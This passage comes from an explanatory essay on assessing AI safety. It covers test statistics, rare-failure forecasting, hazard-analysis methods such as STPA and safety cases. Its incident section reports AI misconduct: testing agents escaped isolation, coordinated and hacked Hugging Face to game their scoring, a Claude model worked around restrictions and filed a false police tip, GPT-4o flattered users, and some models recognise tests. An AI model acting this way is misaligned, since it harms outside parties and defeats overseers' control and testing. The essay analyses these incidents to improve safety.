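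Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 180 instead of about 1,020. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58, and both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

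This mileage is too low to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were as safe. The 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, since it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets.

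The mileage is even weaker evidence about events that could affect the whole fleet at once, such as cyberattacks, which Kalra and Paddock mention as a new cause of crashes. Because the cars share software, an attacker who found one flaw might be able to exploit it in thousands of them at the same time. For this kind of harm, 271 million miles without an attack amount to a few years of experience with one fleet, not hundreds of millions of separate trials.

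Results also vary from place to place, so an average can hide a city where driverless cars do worse. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results can both be right, because they count different crashes over different periods.

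Waymo could gather these miles only by sending driverless cars onto public roads, so the miles couldn't have informed its first decision to do so. A firm making that decision has to rely partly on other evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much such evidence helps in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In their example, a firm is 90% confident before any road tests that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly checked backup system can always stop the car. The firm wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so its odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1.

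Zhao and colleagues then make the most cautious assumption that fits the firm's belief: if the cars aren't 100 times safer, they are very slightly worse than human drivers. Cars like that would often have a clean record too, so the firm needs more miles to rule them out, but 69 million miles without a death are enough. A firm that starts only 10% confident needs 476 million miles to reach 95% confidence. Because the starting belief changes the required mileage about sevenfold, a regulator should examine the reasons for that belief as closely as the mileage.

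### Forecasting rare failures

Marking each test as a pass or a fail wastes information. An agent's answers to the same question vary, so each question has its own probability of producing a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures across far more queries than they test. If the dangerous answer has fixed wording, a developer can compute its probability directly from the model. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times and counting the dangerous answers.

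The forecast depends on how the probability for the riskiest query changes as the number of queries grows. If that probability is written as 10^(−*k*), extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply *k* by about the same fraction. For example, if the riskiest of 100 test messages draws dangerous advice with probability 10^(−8), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10^(−4), then *k* has halved. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2) for the riskiest of 10,000 messages and 10^(−1) for the riskiest of 100,000. The retailer should then expect each day's email to include a message with a one in ten chance of drawing dangerous advice. Yet if it had tried each of its 1,000 test messages once, it would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

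Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for attempted misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of set sizes, their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten, were too low 72% of the time.

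These results are useful, but a tenfold difference can still determine whether passing a conversation to staff is worth $5. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but they checked forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set because generating billions would have cost too much. Butler and Finelli would have been less confident, since they warned that a model of failures can fit well at observable rates and still be wrong at much lower ones.

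Measuring a small probability by repetition is expensive. If an agent answers a question dangerously once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing nothing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with a technique called importance sampling. They collect answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones much more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered version answers dangerously in half of 500 attempts, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the original is then

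0.5 / 5,000 = 1 / 10,000

In their experiments, this method matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it tries each request only once. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small language models trained to refuse such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Larger and newer models may comply less often, but testing each request once could also understate their risk.

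The method requires access to the model's weights, so a retailer that rents a model over the internet can't apply it. The retailer would have to rely on the developer's estimates, which the developer probably made without the retailer's instructions or its customers' messages.

### Tests that differ from real use

The rule of three and both forecasting methods assume that the test messages resemble the real ones. This assumption fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Suppose that 30 of the retailer's 3,000 clean tests in March concerned gifts. Thirty clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on gift conversations. That rate hardly matters while such conversations are rare, but if they make up 30% of the total in December, the agent could fail about 2,850 times a day on gifts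 alone.

The retailer knows that Christmas is coming, so it can prepare by testing more gift returns. Other differences are harder to anticipate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, rewording raised the probability that a model would comply from 0.02% to 45%. If ordinary customers' wording has a similar effect, a retailer that tests one phrasing of a question will learn little about how the model responds to others.

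Old messages make better tests than invented ones, and a small trial with real customers can supply recent messages. But neither can include messages that people will write only after release. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adjust their queries to a model and that users may find new uses for it, but they didn't study how either would affect their forecasts.

A change to the system can also make old tests less relevant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats a car as having a new failure rate after a component is thoroughly retrained or the car moves to another country. Miles driven before the change still provide some evidence if the firm has good reason to think the new rate is no worse. Firms that replace their frontier models every few months would have to make that argument for each new model.

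### Tests that repeat each other

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the retailer's testers write 100 scenarios and have a language model reword each one 30 times. If rewording makes no difference to whether the agent fails, the 3,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound rises from 100 failures a day to 3,000. The rewordings would still help find failures that do depend on wording.

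In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give reasons why failures often come in clusters. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a driverless car to make several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. A false entry in a refund agent's memory could also make repeated failures more likely. Clearing the memory before every test makes the tests independent, but it also prevents the tester from seeing failures that carry over from one task to the next.

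Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is harmless in some cases and too optimistic in others. They also found cases in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. A long run without failures may only show that successes come in clusters and that the tests haven't yet reached a cluster of failures. A few failures that occur far apart are evidence against clustering, so the rest of the record justifies more confidence.

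### Failures that testers miss

A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the retailer's reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous advice they read, 3,000 clean tests count as 1,800, and the bound rises from 100 failures a day to 167. The retailer can estimate that detection rate by adding known examples of bad advice to what the reviewers read, but they may find planted examples easier to spot than real ones.

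Checking answers can also take longer than producing them, as Butler and Finelli pointed out about ordinary software. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the judge. Angell and colleagues did this, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable model could do harm in ways that a judge doesn't detect. A judge can also make the same error in every test. If it marks as safe an answer that says a sparking kettle can be used after ten minutes of cooling, it will do so 300,000 times, and the additional tests won't improve the estimate.

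### Models that recognise tests

Testing also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Tests often contain clues, such as a customer with no order history or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave.

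In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, both reported that newer models showed more signs of recognising tests. A model may remark that a situation looks artificial and still act as it would have anyway. But if a newer model both behaves better and mentions testing more often, testers can't easily tell how much of the improvement will last after release.

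Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of its tests as tests and never fails in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests then count as evidence, and the bound rises to 1,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the clean record gives no bound. The retailer can't correct for this unless it knows what percentage of tests the agent recognises, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

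Using real customers' old emails removes some of the clues that tell an agent it is being tested. This works best for the first message in a conversation. Later replies must respond to what the agent wrote, so a tester or another language model has to invent them, and the invented replies may reveal the test.

### Kinds of failure that nobody looks for

Testers have to decide what a failure is before they can count failures. The agent that volunteers refunds, for example, would pass a test for false claims, leaked data or broken rules. Running 300,000 tests instead of 3,000 would only make the retailer more confident that the agent doesn't make those mistakes.

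Broader measures can catch some of these failures. If the retailer runs the agent on last year's emails and compares the total refunds with what its staff paid out, it will notice the extra spending without having guessed the cause. It can also ask some reviewers to read conversations without a checklist and report anything odd. But someone still has to choose what to measure. If the agent frightened some customers out of legitimate claims on a faulty heater and gave others generous refunds that made up the difference, the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

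After 3,000 clean tests on a random sample of March's email, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that its agent will give dangerous advice no more than about 100 times a day. The claim holds only for email like March's, for advice that its reviewers can recognise as dangerous, and for an agent that treats customers as it treated the testers. The retailer has no such figure for kinds of harm it never thought to check for.

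## Hazard analysis methods applied to AI

Engineers use *hazard analysis* to find harms that nobody has thought to check for. A team asks a fixed set of questions about every part or action of a system. The team can work from a design, so the retailer could start before it had an agent to test. The common methods come from factories, aircraft and power stations, and each rests on assumptions that may not hold for a language model.

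### Going through the parts

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The team writes down how each part could fail and what would happen next. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice, and multiplies the scores to get a priority. Three rows of the retailer's table might look like this.

| Part | Failure | Severity | Frequency | Hard to notice | Priority |
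|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Misreads a delivery date and refuses a valid refund | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Agent | Tells a customer to keep using a kettle that gives off sparks | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Payment system | Takes too long to answer | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The hazard scores are only rankings, so a 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. The product can also be the same for a misread date and a possible house fire. Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for a similar reason.

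Teams also miss some failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the teams' tables with the hospital's incident reports. Neither team had included missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

FMEA assumes that a system has separable parts with known jobs. The payment system is such a part, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that reads dates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method by adding causes of failure outside the model, such as tools that time out and unclear rules about when staff should step in, and by giving each failure a warning signal and a control. This covers more of the system, but the team still has to treat the model as a single part with countless ways to fail.

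### Departures from what the designers intended

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team states what a step should do, then applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "late", "reverse" and "other than" to find ways the step could deviate. Suppose an AI agent should refund the price of an item once the return arrives. "More" could mean refunding the whole order when the customer sent back one item. "Other than" could mean paying a different customer with the same name. "Reverse" could mean charging the customer a second time, which few people would think of unprompted. The team then looks for causes of each deviation and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough.

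This works only if somebody has stated the intention. If the policy leaves goodwill refunds to the agent's discretion, the team has no intended number of refunds to apply "more" to, and it may miss the agent that offers refunds unprompted.

The intention can also be harmful. Suppose the retailer tells the agent to offer vouchers without mentioning that customers can have their money back. An agent that follows this instruction perfectly does not deviate from the retailer's intention, yet customers lose money they were owed. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system that does what its makers intend. Safety engineers also have to consider harm caused by the intention itself.

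### Working back from a harm

A *fault tree* starts from one harm and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. For the retailer to refund a broken vase that isn't broken, a customer has to send a forged photograph, the agent has to accept it and a separate fraud filter has to miss it. All three must happen, so an engineer joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. (She would join alternative causes with an OR gate.) If one conversation in 1,000 contains a forgery, the agent accepts one forgery in 10 and the filter misses one in 20, the rate is

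1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200,000

or one false refund every two days.

The multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent. As with the program that screens the agent's advice, shared blind spots could raise the rate, in this case to one in 20,000, or five a day. Kroll and colleagues describe a related habit in which organisations multiply failure rates that someone, often the part's manufacturer, has merely asserted to be low, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

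Fault trees suit hardware best. Engineers who have run thousands of identical valves know how often one sticks, and which one sticks next is largely a matter of chance. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic. A bug has a definite cause, and the failure can recur until someone changes the design. The agent's one-in-10 rate likewise applies only to the forgeries that testers used, and a fraudster who finds a photograph that works can use it again.

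Makers of safety-critical software apply stricter design and checking rules to more dangerous functions. They assume that how they build a program determines what it does. Khlaaf argues that this assumption fails for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

Khlaaf therefore considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI systems. That seems too strong for the refund agent, since much of the system around the model is ordinary software, and a slow payment system belongs in an FMEA table whether or not an AI model is using it. A team can also work through the questions in these methods without assigning numbers. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA and HAZOP among strategies that don't depend on probabilities.

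### STPA and the customer who writes twice

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out its four stages. To apply them to the refund agent, suppose the retailer holds every refund for a day before paying it.

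The team starts with losses, which are outcomes that the store or its customers can't accept: the store loses money, a customer doesn't get money she is owed, someone is hurt, or private information gets out. It then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the store has committed to paying more than it owes on an order. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the store must never commit to paying more than it owes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same method to derive constraints on much more powerful AI from eight hazards.

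Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Managers give the agent its instructions. The agent orders refunds from the payment system, which reports back the refunds it has paid. Staff can cancel a refund during the one-day hold. The diagram shows both commands and the information that comes back, because anyone who gives commands needs to know the state of what they control.

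**Unsafe control actions.** The team considers four ways each command in the drawing could be unsafe. For the agent's command to issue a refund, they might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A customer is owed money, but the agent tells her that her order doesn't qualify |
| The agent gives it and causes harm | The store has already agreed to refund the order |
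| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent issues the refund before the customer has sent the goods back |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent keeps refunding a monthly charge after the customer has restarted her subscription |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team asks how each unsafe command could come about. The agent could order a second refund because it didn't check for an earlier one, which an FMEA would probably find. But suppose the agent always checks, and it grants a customer a refund on Monday morning. The money hasn't arrived by evening, so she writes again. The agent looks up the order and finds no payment because the refund is still on hold. It issues another, and on Tuesday the store pays both.

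Every part has worked. The agent followed the policy and made its check, the payment system's record was accurate, and the hold lasted exactly a day. In an FMEA, the team asks how each part could fail, so it has little reason to look for this problem, though a sharp engineer might notice it anyway. In STPA, the team asks what information the agent acts on and whether that information could be out of date, which leads it to the problem.

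If the agent grants 10,000 refunds a day and one customer in 50 writes again during the hold, the store pays 200 refunds twice. Staff watching for a sudden run of false refunds could easily miss 200 duplicates scattered among the rest. The problem is simple to fix once someone notices it, because the payment system only has to report refunds on hold along with completed ones.

### STPA in practice

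*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that can read a calendar, move events and send emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, a leak that comes from using the tools together even though each one works correctly.

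The researchers listed what users and colleagues value, such as privacy and prompt notice, and defined a corresponding loss for each. From these losses they derived rules for software outside the agent to enforce, for example that an email must not contain details that should be kept from its recipient. They checked the rules with Alloy, a tool that examines every sequence of steps in a formal model, up to a set length. It found leaks only when the rules were absent. The guarantee depends on correct labels, so a private appointment mistakenly marked as public could still leak. The researchers had tested only a model of the system and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

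Evidence that STPA prevents accidents in practice is limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Hazard analysis can take little time. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems, and each method took 10 to 12 hours for one scope, such as an artist using a demonstration model. But the choice of scope can change the results drastically. If a retailer's diagram of its system leaves out the warehouse, the team won't ask what happens when warehouse staff record returns a day late.

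STPA also assumes that the team can draw a diagram of who controls what. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that a component of an AI system can be a controller in one context and controlled in another, and adapts the method to allow several changing diagrams. For example, a customer who hides instructions in an attached invoice may start to control the agent, and a diagram that shows her only as sending requests would then be wrong.

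### Models without a fixed purpose

Unlike the retailer, which knows what its agent is for, the developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to analyse. Khlaaf suggests borrowing an idea from driverless cars, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. Khlaaf would have firms assess a model separately for each use, much as aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. The retailer could assess its agent for "questions about orders from our own store". A developer with thousands of business customers can't examine each of their uses, so much of the work would fall to those customers.

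Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for methods suited to catastrophic risks from AI models. They found more than 100 techniques, mostly in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They excluded many hardware methods and thought fault trees were too simple on their own, because fault trees reduce causes to yes-or-no events in straight chains. They included STPA, but more strongly recommended risk taxonomies, grids of likelihood against severity, and the Delphi technique, which pools experts' forecasts. They also warned that all these techniques together would not be enough.

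*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) builds on the kind of analysis that Kaplan and Garrick defended for nuclear reactors. Analysts consider aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and sample possible hazards from each. They trace the paths from hazard to harm in both directions, estimate the risk, and record their reasoning and uncertainty. Sampling lets them start without a complete list of hazards, but they make no separate estimate for a hazard they never sample.

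Ziosi and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Analysts have no systematic way to identify unprecedented events. Many developers' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on the tools and settings that customers will give it. Safeguards are also hard to assess. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how well theirs work, but many AI safeguards are too new to have such a record.

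### Taxonomies and incident records

A *risk taxonomy* sorts known risks into categories so that gaps become visible. Koessler and Schuett give an example from aviation, where risk managers divide unsafe acts into errors and violations, then divide errors into those of decision, skill and perception. An airline that has listed only errors of decision and skill can see that it has yet to consider violations and errors of perception.

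The retailer could sort the failures it has listed by who is harmed and whether anyone intended the harm. If it finds no accidental harms to outsiders on its list, it might realise that the agent could send a courier to the wrong house. But the taxonomy gives no similar reason to consider that the agent might offer refunds nobody requested, because that failure is an accidental harm to the store, and that category already contains the refund paid twice.

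Incident records help identify failures too ordinary for experts to think of, such as missed doses of antibiotics. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect such cases for AI, but they have gaps because reporting is voluntary.

### Hazards suggested by language models

Hazard analysis is slow, repetitive work, so engineers have tried giving it to language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from earlier studies. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and judged only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim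 and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results, with high accuracy on STPA tasks measured against engineers' own analyses.

In *SAFARI*, a larger comparison, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified car-safety engineers and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the analyses were about a car whose motor delivers power when it shouldn't. With three examples to imitate, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But none scored above 0.2 for describing how the accident would unfold in the given situation. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model put the car on a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver could stop in time.

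The models also had to place each situation in a safety class, based on how often it arises, how badly it could hurt someone and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 on a measure that weights all classes equally and gives 1 for perfect agreement with the engineers. A few simple rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to reason step by step, the models more often made the serious error of assigning no special safety requirement where the engineers had assigned one. The share of such cases rose from 15% to 41%.

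Two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time. Agreement is easier when people check existing answers than when they write their own, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may also do better. Still, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports the same pattern across earlier work. Language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures, but they score severity, frequency and ease of detection inconsistently. The retailer would do better to use a model for suggestions and leave the ratings to people.

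Software can make a model more thorough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action under every command. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. However, the model also writes the control structure, and any command it leaves out gets no slots. The researchers ran the tool on its own design to see how many of their 29 safety principles for it would reappear. Two strong models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. The researchers counted these by searching for matching words, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the analysis.

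A model's list can also change how people search. Siddique argues that engineers who read it first spend most of their effort checking it, and tend to doubt hazards that the model didn't mention. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%, and neither is better or worse at finding the ones the other misses. If they work separately and pool their lists, they find

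1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%

If she reads the model's list first, she may find only 30% of what it missed, and together they find

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%

which is less than she would have found alone. With these figures, the model's list does harm whenever reading it first cuts her success at finding the remaining hazards below 40%.

Siddique supports the argument with research on automation in general, including an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was bad at. The size of the effect on safety engineers is a guess. But the precaution takes little effort, since the engineer only has to write her own list before she opens the model's.

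### Safety cases

Once a firm has analysed its hazards, it can present the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. How safe is safe enough is a separate decision. The retailer's main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to handle refund email for its own store, and it might rest on four others:

1. False refunds cannot cost more than $1 million a day, because the payment system has a cap that a programmer has checked.
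2. The agent rarely gives dangerous advice, because reviewers found none in 3,000 tests.
3. The agent does not refund an order twice, because it checked for an earlier payment in every test.
4. No other hazard is serious enough to matter.

Suppose the team skipped STPA and never thought of the customer who writes twice. The evidence for the third claim is accurate, since the agent does check every time, but the claim is false, and each day the store pays 200 refunds twice. The first claim still holds. If the hazard the team missed were instead a leak of customers' addresses, the first three claims could all be true and the agent could still be unsafe.

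A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support because no one can prove that a list of hazards is complete. The retailer can only show how well it searched, by recording which methods it used, who took part and what each method added. If STPA came last and found nothing that FMEA and HAZOP had missed, the claim becomes somewhat more believable, but if it found ten new hazards, the team should keep looking. Mylius argues that a firm without a systematic method can't be highly confident that it has missed no significant risk. In 2025, the frontier developers' published safety frameworks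 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no framework described a systematic method.

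## Whether recent AI failures could have been foreseen

A better search for hazards helps a firm that doesn't know about a danger, but does little for one that already knows and carries on. Looking at what firms knew before real failures helps show which problem is more common. Firms and outside investigators have described four failures from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to compare them on the same questions: whether anyone had described this kind of failure before, whether the firm had a warning sign, whether more testing time would probably have exposed the fault, and whether a known safeguard would have limited the harm without anyone predicting the details.

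### An update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

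OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Researchers already knew about this mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that match their views. OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for it.

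Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it, and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

Running the same trial for longer would only have produced stronger evidence that people enjoy flattery. OpenAI needed to measure something else, which might not have taken long, since it recognised the problem within two days of the full release. It stopped the harm by restoring the old version, and this would have worked equally well for a fault that nobody had ever discussed.

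### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including a research model it never intended to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

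The agents' motive would have been hard to guess. Many had impossible tasks and had already found a way to cheat, but they believed the scoring software would check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

AI systems cheating on their tasks was a familiar kind of failure, dating back at least to OpenAI's boat-racing program. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had shown "a willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete tasks. Cooperation on this scale was new. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The attack surprised even one of the outside investigators, who wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised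 me* in Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI had several signs that its agents were getting out of their enclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In July, the leaders handling the outage still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
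| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI shut the service down, closed known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, about two weeks after the June alert. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* treats the May sighting as the most troubling entry in this record because a team saw forbidden behaviour and the information went no further.

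Longer testing would have made matters worse, because the tests caused the harm. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI could have used extra time better between 5 and 7 July, by working out what the agents had been doing and only then restarting them.

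OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so the version available in early July might have missed more. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert didn't stop the test. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT are a second known safeguard. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, this safeguard cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task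 by a factor of more than 100. Neither safeguard required anyone to predict that the target would be Hugging Face.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

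The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. But the police were angry and stressed that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic informed them only on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

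Anthropic could have predicted that a random selection of web pages would include forms, that some of those forms would go to people who act on them, and that an agent that had to carry out tasks on the pages would fill some of them in. Probably no one there had thought about murder tips specifically.

Anthropic's warning signs were less specific than OpenAI's. The April risk report was about a different model. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that other Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests between April and July. But Anthropic disclosed this in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack and may not have known about it on 18 July.

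An afternoon of test runs on saved copies of web pages would probably have shown that Claude submits forms. Using copies throughout, or blocking submissions, would have stopped the false tip and any other false message. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more sophisticated safeguard, a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. This might not have stopped the tip in the Philadelphia case, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet. In October Anthropic took the blunter step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

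### Driverless cars in closed lanes

Before Waymo offered freeway rides, it tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Road works were a known difficulty for driverless cars. In 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise got stuck in wet concrete at a construction site in San Francisco.

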